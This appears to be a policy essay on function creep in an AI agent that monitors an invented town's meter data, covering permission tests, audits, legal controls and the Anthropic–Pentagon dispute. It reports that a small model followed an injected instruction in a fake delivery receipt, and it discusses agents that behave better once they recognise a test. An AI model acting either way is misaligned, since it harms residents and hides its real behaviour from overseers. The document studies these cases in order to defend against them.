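The last column directly measures creep. Under both of the looser rules, the agent can still read the file at step 2, and can still read the file and change the setting at step 3, which makes three points. Only taking permissions away reduces creep. Granting them only when the agent needs them halves the total but leaves creep unchanged.

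The main results come from 12 workflows that the researchers constructed, with four to seven steps each. The average totals under the three rules were 26, 13 and 0. These totals follow from arithmetic, because a workflow with $n$ steps and one permission per step gives $n(n-1)$, $n(n-1)/2$ and 0. The exercise therefore checks that the software counts correctly, and doesn't measure how much creep real agents have. The strictest rule also required exact information about which permission each step needed, which a real system would have to work out.

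Yu and colleagues also ran one small language model, Qwen2 7B, on a simulated email task. After the model had sent an approved message, it received a false delivery receipt with an instruction to send another message to an outsider. The model tried to do so in all 12 runs that included this trick. It succeeded in the nine runs in which it still had permission to send, and failed in the three in which the permission had expired. Expiry can therefore contain a mistake the model doesn't recognise. But each permission rule had only three runs, with identical sequences of actions, so the experiment can't be used to estimate how often such mistakes happen.

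In the invented town, the three steps might be reading meters, planning visits and writing to nurses. If the agent can still read meters while it writes, a misleading line in a nurse's reply could lead it to read more of them. The town can also count unneeded access in days instead of steps. If it opens access to the readings for a ten-day heat wave and closes it after 90 days, 80 of those days are unneeded, even if the agent never uses the access.

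### Building the test

CreepScope measures what an agent could do. A tester can take these steps to find out what the agent and the town actually do over the months.

1. Freeze a baseline on the day of approval. Write down which people the agent monitors, which types of data it uses, how long anyone keeps them, who receives them or could demand them, and for what purposes. Save the versions of the model, instructions and software, and give a copy of everything to somebody outside the town government.
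2. Have the database log the same five things whenever anyone opens or transfers a record.
3. Run an ablation test on each source at regular intervals, to see whether it still helps.
4. Replay old cases and compare the agent's behaviour with its behaviour at approval.
5. Put the agent under pressure by offering it new data and harder targets, and see whether it takes the data or asks first.

The ablation tests should cover retention as well as sources. The tester hides all data older than a day and checks whether the agent finds fewer people. Organisations can also check whether the whole system is useful. FOX 7 Austin's *City of Taylor terminates contract with Flock Safety* reports that Taylor, Texas, removed its eight Flock cameras in November 2026 after police concluded that they had used the cameras far less than expected and that the cameras hadn't been useful in solving crime.

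Replaying old cases helps a tester tell whether the agent has changed or the world has. Suppose the original agent read 2,000 meters on a saved day, and the current one tries to read 3,500 when that day is replayed. The weather and the residents are identical, so the agent must have changed. The tester can then clear the agent's notes and run the day again. If the extra requests disappear, something in the notes caused them. If they continue, the cause is probably the model, its instructions or its software. Language models' outputs vary from run to run, so the tester should repeat each day several times with both versions.

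But saving real cases is itself a form of creep. If the town keeps one day's readings from 2,000 homes for a year to replay them, the exposure is $2{,}000\times1\times365=730{,}000$. It is better to use invented residents with realistic patterns, or readings from a few volunteers who have agreed to this use.

For the pressure test, the tester can reuse the simulated town from the one-day test and raise the target from 43 people in danger to 60, a number the agent can't reliably reach with the approved data. The agent fails if it takes unapproved readings, keeps yesterday's readings in its notes, or repeats a request until a tired official agrees. Repeating the test every few months with the same target and temptation shows whether the agent has become more likely to overstep.

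### Where a 300-fold rise comes from

Suppose the town approves an agent that reads one type of data, electricity use, from 2,000 residents and keeps it for one day. Some years later the agent monitors all 10,000 residents, uses both electricity readings and audio, and keeps everything for 30 days. Exposure has risen from 2,000 to

$$10{,}000\times 2\times 30=600{,}000,$$

which is 300 times as much. The number of people found has risen from 45.5 to 80, or less than twice as many.

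| Change (invented figures) | Exposure afterwards | Exposure multiplied by | People found | Additional people found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As approved | 2,000 | – | 45.5 | – |
| Read meters in all ten districts | 10,000 | 5 | 65.7 | 20.2 |
| Add audio | 20,000 | 2 | about 80 | about 14 |
| Keep the data for 30 days | 600,000 | 30 | about 80 | 0 |

In this order, extending retention accounts for 580,000 of the 598,000 units of additional exposure, or 97%. If the town had extended retention first, it would have added only 58,000, or about 10%, and the later steps would have accounted for the other 90%. Dividing the logarithm of each multiplier by the logarithm of 300 gives shares that don't depend on the order: 28% for the additional residents, 12% for the audio and 60% for longer retention.

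To decide what to do now, it is simpler to consider reversing one change at a time. Going back to one day's retention would reduce exposure from 600,000 to 20,000, and the agent would still find 80 people, so the town should do this immediately. The other two changes did help people, but the meters added about 400 units of exposure per additional person found, and the audio added about 700.

Exposure is a rough measure because it counts a day of audio from someone's kitchen the same as a day of meter readings. It also doesn't include who receives the data or why, so it would not have detected what happened in Singapore. The tester should therefore report any new recipient or purpose separately, however little data is involved.

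### How many log entries to check

Software can check every log entry for an unapproved home, type of data or recipient. Purpose is much harder to check automatically, because somebody has to find out whether the stated reason was true. A reviewer will usually have time to do this for only a sample of the entries.

If 1% of all entries are misuses, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one, by the same calculation as for the agent's messages. So if a reviewer checks 300 random entries and finds no misuse, the town can be fairly confident that the rate is below 1%. But if only one entry in a thousand is a misuse, the same sample has a 26% chance of including one. The calculation assumes that the reviewer recognises every misuse she sees. If she recognises only half, she needs to check about 600 entries for a 95% chance of finding one when the rate is 1%.

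It takes many more entries to show that misuse is increasing. Let $p_1$ be the rate in the first period and $p_2$ the rate in the second. The number of entries to check in each period is approximately

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}.$$

The 1.96 means that if nothing has changed, the test will wrongly report a change 5% of the time. The 0.84 means that it will detect a real change of this size 80% of the time. For a rise from 1% to 2%, the formula gives about 2,300 entries per period. At two minutes per entry, reviewing them would take about 77 hours, compared with ten hours for 300 entries. A small town might do the larger review once a year and the smaller one every month.

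A random sample of searches can easily miss one person's misuse of a system. TechRadar's *Flock’s network is a form of ‘indiscriminate mass surveillance,’ judge rules* cites an estimate by the news site 404 Media that police make more than 100,000 warrantless searches of Flock's system each month. If an officer looked up his former wife's plate 20 times among 100,000 searches, a random sample of 300 would have about a 6% chance of including any of those 20. Sorting the log by officer and plate would group them together. The reviewer should therefore combine a random sample, which estimates the overall rate of misuse, with a targeted search for patterns such as repeated lookups, searches outside working hours and case codes that match no case.

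### Missing entries and agents that recognise a test

All these figures assume that the log is complete. An official who exports a file to a memory stick or reads an address over the telephone may leave no entry. People who know they are misusing data have the most reason to avoid the log, and a larger sample cannot correct for the missing entries.

One way to find gaps in a log is to compare it with a log kept by another organisation. If the electricity company's log shows 2,600 readings sent and the town's shows 2,000 received, somebody has to explain the other 600. The town can also plant files for a few invented households. If the housing office writes to one of them about a lodger, the data have reached that office, whether or not the transfer was logged. To measure how well the review works, an auditor can arrange 20 improper searches and count how many the reviewers catch.

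A trained agent may also behave better when it recognises a test. It may notice that the invented residents' files are too tidy, or that the tester always raises the target in the same words. It would then pass every pressure test while its behaviour in the real town got worse.

The tester can check whether the agent behaves differently in tests by comparing them with real days that had similar weather. If the agent opens 2,000 records in the tests and 2,400 in the town, the tests aren't measuring its normal behaviour. The tester can also plant files among the records that the agent has no reason to open, and have the software return a blank page and log the attempt. If the agent opens 1% of such files at random, there is a 95% chance that it will open at least one of 300 planted files. A careful agent might learn to recognise planted files too, so the access log from its ordinary work is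 the most reliable evidence, and the town should trust that log over the tests if they differ.

### Telling creep from improvement

A town that treated every change as creep could never correct a mistake in its first plan. Some new uses of data are clearly valuable. Kornweitz describes how Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues used data from a system that scored patients' health risks to investigate race, which was not one of its variables. They found that the system gave Black patients lower risk scores than equally sick white patients. It was not designed for this investigation, but the finding could help the patients whose needs the system had underestimated.

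According to Kornweitz, Koops recommends that operators regularly reassess what a system does and argue why any change fits the system's purpose. That puts the burden of proof on the operator, but the timing of the argument matters too. Danish police spent more than four years building a practice around burglars before parliament approved registering them, changing the law to fit the practice. Singapore's parliament also acted after the fact, although it narrowed what the police could do.

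In the invented town, reading meters in the cooler districts could be creep or an improvement. It finds about 20 more people but means monitoring 8,000 others, and earlier calculations suggested that reasonable residents could disagree about whether that is worthwhile. If the town publishes the figures, asks residents and then approves the change, the change is an improvement. If the agent starts reading those meters on its own, or an official switches them on during a bad week and nobody switches them off, it is creep, even though the same people benefit. Longer retention would not be an improvement even if the town followed the same steps, because the ablation test shows that it helps nobody.

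When the town approves a change, it should add a new baseline and keep the old one. If a yearly review compares exposure only with the previous year and accepts any increase below 25%, exposure could grow by 20% every year and pass every review. After ten years, it would be about six times what the residents first agreed to.

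## Keeping the limits in force after deployment

A failed test is useful only if somebody has the power to act on it. Suppose a replayed day in the invented town shows that the agent now tries to read 3,500 meters instead of 2,000. The official who runs the scheme won't want to stop it in the middle of a heat wave, and the supplier may lose its contract if it admits a fault. Before launch, the town should therefore appoint an outside reviewer who can cut off the agent's access to data without the consent of either. She should be able to give that order directly to the electricity company, because otherwise the town could ignore her and keep receiving readings.

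A reviewer may hesitate to close all access to the readings if she knows how many people the town would miss with only its clinic counts. But the simple program from the one-day test finds as many people as an agent that follows the approved plan. If the town keeps that program ready, she can switch off the agent and the visits will go on as before.

| What a test finds (invented examples) | Who acts | What happens |
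|---|---|---|
| The agent opens unapproved records | The reviewer | She suspends the agent that day, and the town uses the simple program |
| The housing office has obtained readings | The reviewer | She stops the readings at the electricity company and tells the residents affected |
| A data source no longer helps | The town council | It removes the source from the approved plan |
| The agent fails again after a repair | The town council | The scheme ends unless the council votes in public to continue it |

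### Eight controls and how people evade them

A written purpose, such as "to find residents over 75 who are in danger from heat", lets the reviewer reject a search for lodgers without debating whether finding lodgers would be useful. Officials can evade this limit by writing a vague purpose, such as "resident wellbeing". A general law can also override the written purpose, as Singapore's Criminal Procedure Code did with TraceTogether.

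An *expiry date* stops a temporary scheme from becoming permanent by default. The usual way around it is routine renewal. In 2001 the US Patriot Act gave investigators a broad power to demand business records, due to expire at the end of 2005. Congress kept renewing it, and from 2006 the National Security Agency used it to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. The public learned of this only in 2013, so it couldn't object at the earlier renewals. The power lapsed in 2020. A town should publish what its agent has done before any vote to extend the scheme.

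*Deletion* limits what a thief, a court or a future official can obtain, but it often misses copies. Once immigration officials had passed Medicaid data to Palantir, for example, deleting their own copy would have left Palantir's in place, and patients had to trust Palantir's word that it had purged it. If one of the town's planted households turns up in a search after the deletion date, a copy has survived.

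*Access that lapses after use* can stop an agent that somebody has misled, as it did in the CreepScope experiment. But this works only where something checks the permission. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese identity system in which a service can check an agent's credential at every call. An agent whose credential has been revoked then fails at its next call, but services that don't ask for a credential may still accept it. An agent can also copy what it needs into its notes before its access ends.

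*Separate approval for each new use* prevents a series of small extensions that nobody would have accepted all at once. Officials can get around it by starting a new use before they seek approval. San Francisco's 2019 ordinance required city departments to get approval from the city's legislature before using new surveillance technology. In 2024 voters let the police use a new tool for up to a year before submitting a policy for it. By then the police may depend on the tool, which makes refusal harder.

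An *independent audit* can find misuse that insiders would prefer to ignore, but the organisation under audit often decides what the auditor sees. In Smithfield, Virginia, no one revealed the police's illegal data sharing until a newspaper did. The auditor needs her own copy of the log and the right to choose which entries to investigate.

*Notice to those monitored* lets people challenge mistakes, and its absence was one reason SyRI was stopped. But notice does little for people who can't refuse monitoring. *Regulation, Power, and the Compliance Paradox* (Albayaydh, Flechais and Zhao, 2026) compares 30 interviews about smart homes in Jordan from 2022 with 28 from 2025, after the country had passed a data protection law. The law made people more aware of privacy but didn't clearly cover private homes. Households that had justified watching their domestic workers on security grounds now described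 it as legal. Many of these workers are migrants who can't change jobs or leave the country without their employer's written approval. The interviews can't show how common this is, but they show how people can use an incomplete law to justify monitoring.

*Shutdown* is the last resort, but the equipment may outlast it. In Dayton, a licence-plate camera went back into service. Dependence on the system is a bigger obstacle. In March 2026 the US Department of Defense declared the AI company Anthropic a supply-chain risk, effective immediately. Yet it also required the company to keep providing its model for up to six months, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A town that has no other way to plan its visits will find it just as hard to stop using its monitoring agent.

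### European law

In the European Union, some of these controls are legal duties. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to collect personal data only for specified, explicit purposes and not to use it in ways incompatible with those purposes, a rule called *purpose limitation*. It also requires data minimisation.

To judge whether a new use is compatible with the original purpose, the organisation must consider how closely the two purposes are linked, the setting in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data are, how the new use could affect people, and what safeguards exist. Finding people in danger from heat has little to do with billing them for electricity. If the invented town were in Europe, it would probably need either consent or a specific law to use billing data this way.

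The second of these routes is also a weakness, because a parliament can authorise an incompatible use for aims such as public health or fighting crime, provided the law is necessary and proportionate. A legislature may therefore be able to give a housing office meter readings that purpose limitation could otherwise stop it from taking.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening parts of the GDPR in a package called the digital omnibus. As first published, the proposal treated reuse for research or statistics as compatible with the original purpose, without the usual assessment. It also said that data are not personal for an organisation that can't reasonably identify the people in them. If the electricity company sent the town readings labelled with code numbers, the town might claim that the GDPR didn't apply to it. This rule would be dangerous for meter readings, because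 a few known facts can single out a household.

Two of the outright bans in the EU's AI Act matter here. The first is on *social scoring*, which means rating people over time by their behaviour or character and then treating them badly in an unrelated setting, or disproportionately badly in any setting. Sending a nurse to a resident who hasn't boiled a kettle is not bad treatment, but giving the housing office a score based on her kettle use might well break the ban.

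The second ban prohibits inferring emotions at work or school, except for medical or safety reasons. It covers only inferences from biometric data such as faces and voices, so it doesn't apply to software that reads typed messages for signs of distress. It also doesn't cover homes, so it wouldn't rule out the microphones in the town's kitchens.

The Act imposes further duties, such as record-keeping and human oversight, on "high-risk" systems, including some that decide who gets essential public services. The AI part of the omnibus became law in July 2026 and postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. A town that launched its agent in the summer of 2027 would not yet have to comply with them, but the GDPR and the two bans would still apply.

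### Exemptions for security agencies

The GDPR leaves national security to member states, and the AI Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. Welfare data therefore lose much of their protection when they reach an intelligence agency.

Britain has its own data protection law, with similar exemptions. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, a study published in November 2026, concludes that UK intelligence agencies use AI with few guardrails. It finds that the agencies appear to use AI to make sense of vast amounts of public and private data. They can probably also map people's relationships, predict their movements and identify targets. Even when the government regulates AI, it exempts these agencies from many of the rules.

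The study relies on leaks, procurement notices and public statements because the agencies reveal so little. It is therefore better evidence of secrecy than of what any particular system does. But the secrecy matters too, because it means people are not told about the monitoring and it makes an independent audit much harder.

### American states and cities

The United States has no federal equivalent of the GDPR, so protection depends on where someone lives and who is watching. Illinois requires companies to get written consent before collecting a voiceprint or face scan, but the law exempts local governments and their contractors, so it would not apply to a town's microphones. The court order on Medicaid data protects patients only in the states that sued. Whether police need a warrant to search licence-plate records depends on the judge. Bondank and Cavedon (2026) argue in *The Law Can't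 Keep Up with Flock's AI Surveillance* that the law hasn't caught up with a camera network that can now track dissenters.

### Limits set by AI companies

AI companies also set their own limits. For example, OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 forbade customers from inferring people's emotions at work or school, much as the AI Act does. In principle, such rules can bind even an agency that the law exempts. In 2026, Anthropic tried to keep two of its own limits in a military contract.

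In January the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked to use Anthropic's models for "all lawful purposes", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Anthropic refused to allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive argued in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) that the law has fallen behind the technology. American agencies can buy detailed records of people's movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may reveal little, but AI can automatically combine them into a picture of anyone's life, on a massive scale. He added that, to Anthropic's knowledge, these two limits had not held back the military's use of its models.

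Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's spokesman, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal. The government mainly objected to giving a supplier any say. According to Fox News, Todd Blanche of the Justice Department wrote that operational control belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company". Thayer (2026), writing for a pro-Trump think tank in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that a company creates operational uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful uses of a system the military depends on.

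The disagreement about surveillance is over what the law already allows. Parnell says mass surveillance is illegal. If so, a contract for "all lawful purposes" already excludes it, and Anthropic's exception doesn't restrict the department any further. But Amodei says agencies may lawfully buy and combine records on millions of people, and the exception may be all that prevents this if he is right.

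OpenAI, which announced its own deal with the Department of War on 28 February, ran into the same problem. It accepted "all lawful purposes" but named red lines that included mass domestic surveillance and automated decisions such as "social credit". According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the original contract mentioned only "private information", which left out data bought from brokers. After criticism, OpenAI and the department added a ban on domestic surveillance that covers purchased data. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) adds that any work for the department's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement.

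The new clause forbids only "intentional" and "deliberate" surveillance. Tech Policy Press asks what that means for Americans whose records turn up incidentally in a large dataset. Transformer objects that the government has previously stretched "technically legal" to cover sweeping surveillance. OpenAI says it can check compliance itself because its models run only in the cloud, alongside its own monitoring software. This is stronger than a promise, but it doesn't let anyone else check. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said the world shouldn't have to rely on trust in AI labs or intelligence agencies (TechRadar).

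### The court cases

On 27 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a designation that allows the government to exclude a company from defence contracts. President Trump also told the federal government to stop working with the company (Fortune). The department relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts.

In August, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company in California, finding that its products posed no meaningful threat to national security and that the designation was unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other statute.

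Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) sets out the appeals court's reasons. Anthropic's model, Claude, had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and the company had said that a possible military operation would break its terms. The majority thought it reasonable to fear that people might die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation. It held that FASCSA doesn't require a supplier to have bad motives, but the dissenting judge disagreed. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) criticises the ruling, pointing out that Anthropic had resolved the refusals and that the government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the model after deployment.

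Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Such requests rarely succeed, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects this one to succeed because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now the designation stands, and the department says it has stopped using Anthropic's products (MeriTalk, *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*).

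### Should a supplier have a veto?

A supplier may see what its system makes possible years before a legislature does, and it can refuse a use immediately. Its refusal also leaves the customer free to buy elsewhere, but that makes the refusal weak. The Department of Defense had an agreement with OpenAI a day after Hegseth's order. A company can also drop its limits when they become expensive, or refuse uses that voters have chosen and courts have approved. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Guariglia (2026) argues in *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* that privacy should rest on statute instead of negotiations between companies and the military.

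We can avoid much of the difficulty by distinguishing between refusing a new use and interrupting a service people already rely on. In the invented town, the supplier should be free to refuse to build a search for lodgers and to tell the reviewer that somebody asked for one, but it should not be able to switch off the agent on the hottest day of the year because it disagrees with officials about a clause. The reviewer or a court can settle that dispute while the approved visits continue.

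The government's fear that a model will refuse in the middle of an operation is a good reason to restrict interruptions, but a weaker reason to punish a company for stating its limits before signing. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether, under the ruling, a logistics firm that won't send staff to a war zone without protection would also be a security risk. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* says the government can now use the statute against domestic suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs. If the ruling survives, American suppliers will probably be more reluctant to insist on limits.

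### Dividing the data between two holders

Another way to avoid relying on one party is to make sure that no single party holds enough data to misuse. *Split-knowledge binding*, a method from He and colleagues, applies this idea to the different problem of tracing the person responsible for an AI agent without revealing that person to every service the agent deals with.

1. A person proves her identity once to China's Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police. The ministry sends a reference number, but no name, to a second agency, the State Information Center.
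2. The center links this number to the person's agent and issues the agent a credential.
3. The agent shows the credential to services that require one. They learn that a verified person is responsible for the agent, but not who she is.
4. To trace the agent, a legal authority must order the center to hand over the reference number, then order the ministry to match it to a name.

Neither agency alone can identify the agent's owner. But He and colleagues, some of whom work for organisations that run the system, acknowledge its limits. Both agencies belong to the same state, and no technical safeguard prevents an improper trace if an authority compels both to cooperate. All of one person's agents share a reference number, so the center can build a profile of that person's activity without knowing their name. Joining is voluntary now, but pressure to join will grow as more services require the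 credential.

The paper lists function creep among the risks and says that no architecture can supply courts that really constrain the authorities. Its framework advises against using the method where such courts are missing, but the paper leaves open whether China has them. It predates the system's public launch, which was due in the third quarter of 2026, so it contains no evidence of how the safeguards work in practice.

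They also compare their design with one that uses cryptography to make a trace impossible unless several parties cooperate. They concede that the cryptographic design would resist abuse better, but it is harder to run across a whole country, and the state would probably appoint those parties anyway.

The invented town could divide its data in a similar way. The electricity company would send readings from the 2,000 homes in the hot districts under code numbers and keep the list that matches codes to addresses. When the agent flagged 139 homes, the company would give the nurses those addresses. The town would not receive addresses for the other 1,861 homes, so an official could not simply look up a resident she suspected of having a lodger.

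The company would still hold both halves because it has to bill its customers, so the division would not protect residents from anyone who can compel the company. But it would make misuse by the town easier to notice. An official who wanted more addresses would have to ask the company for them, and the reviewer could compare the company's record of requests with the agent's list of flagged homes.
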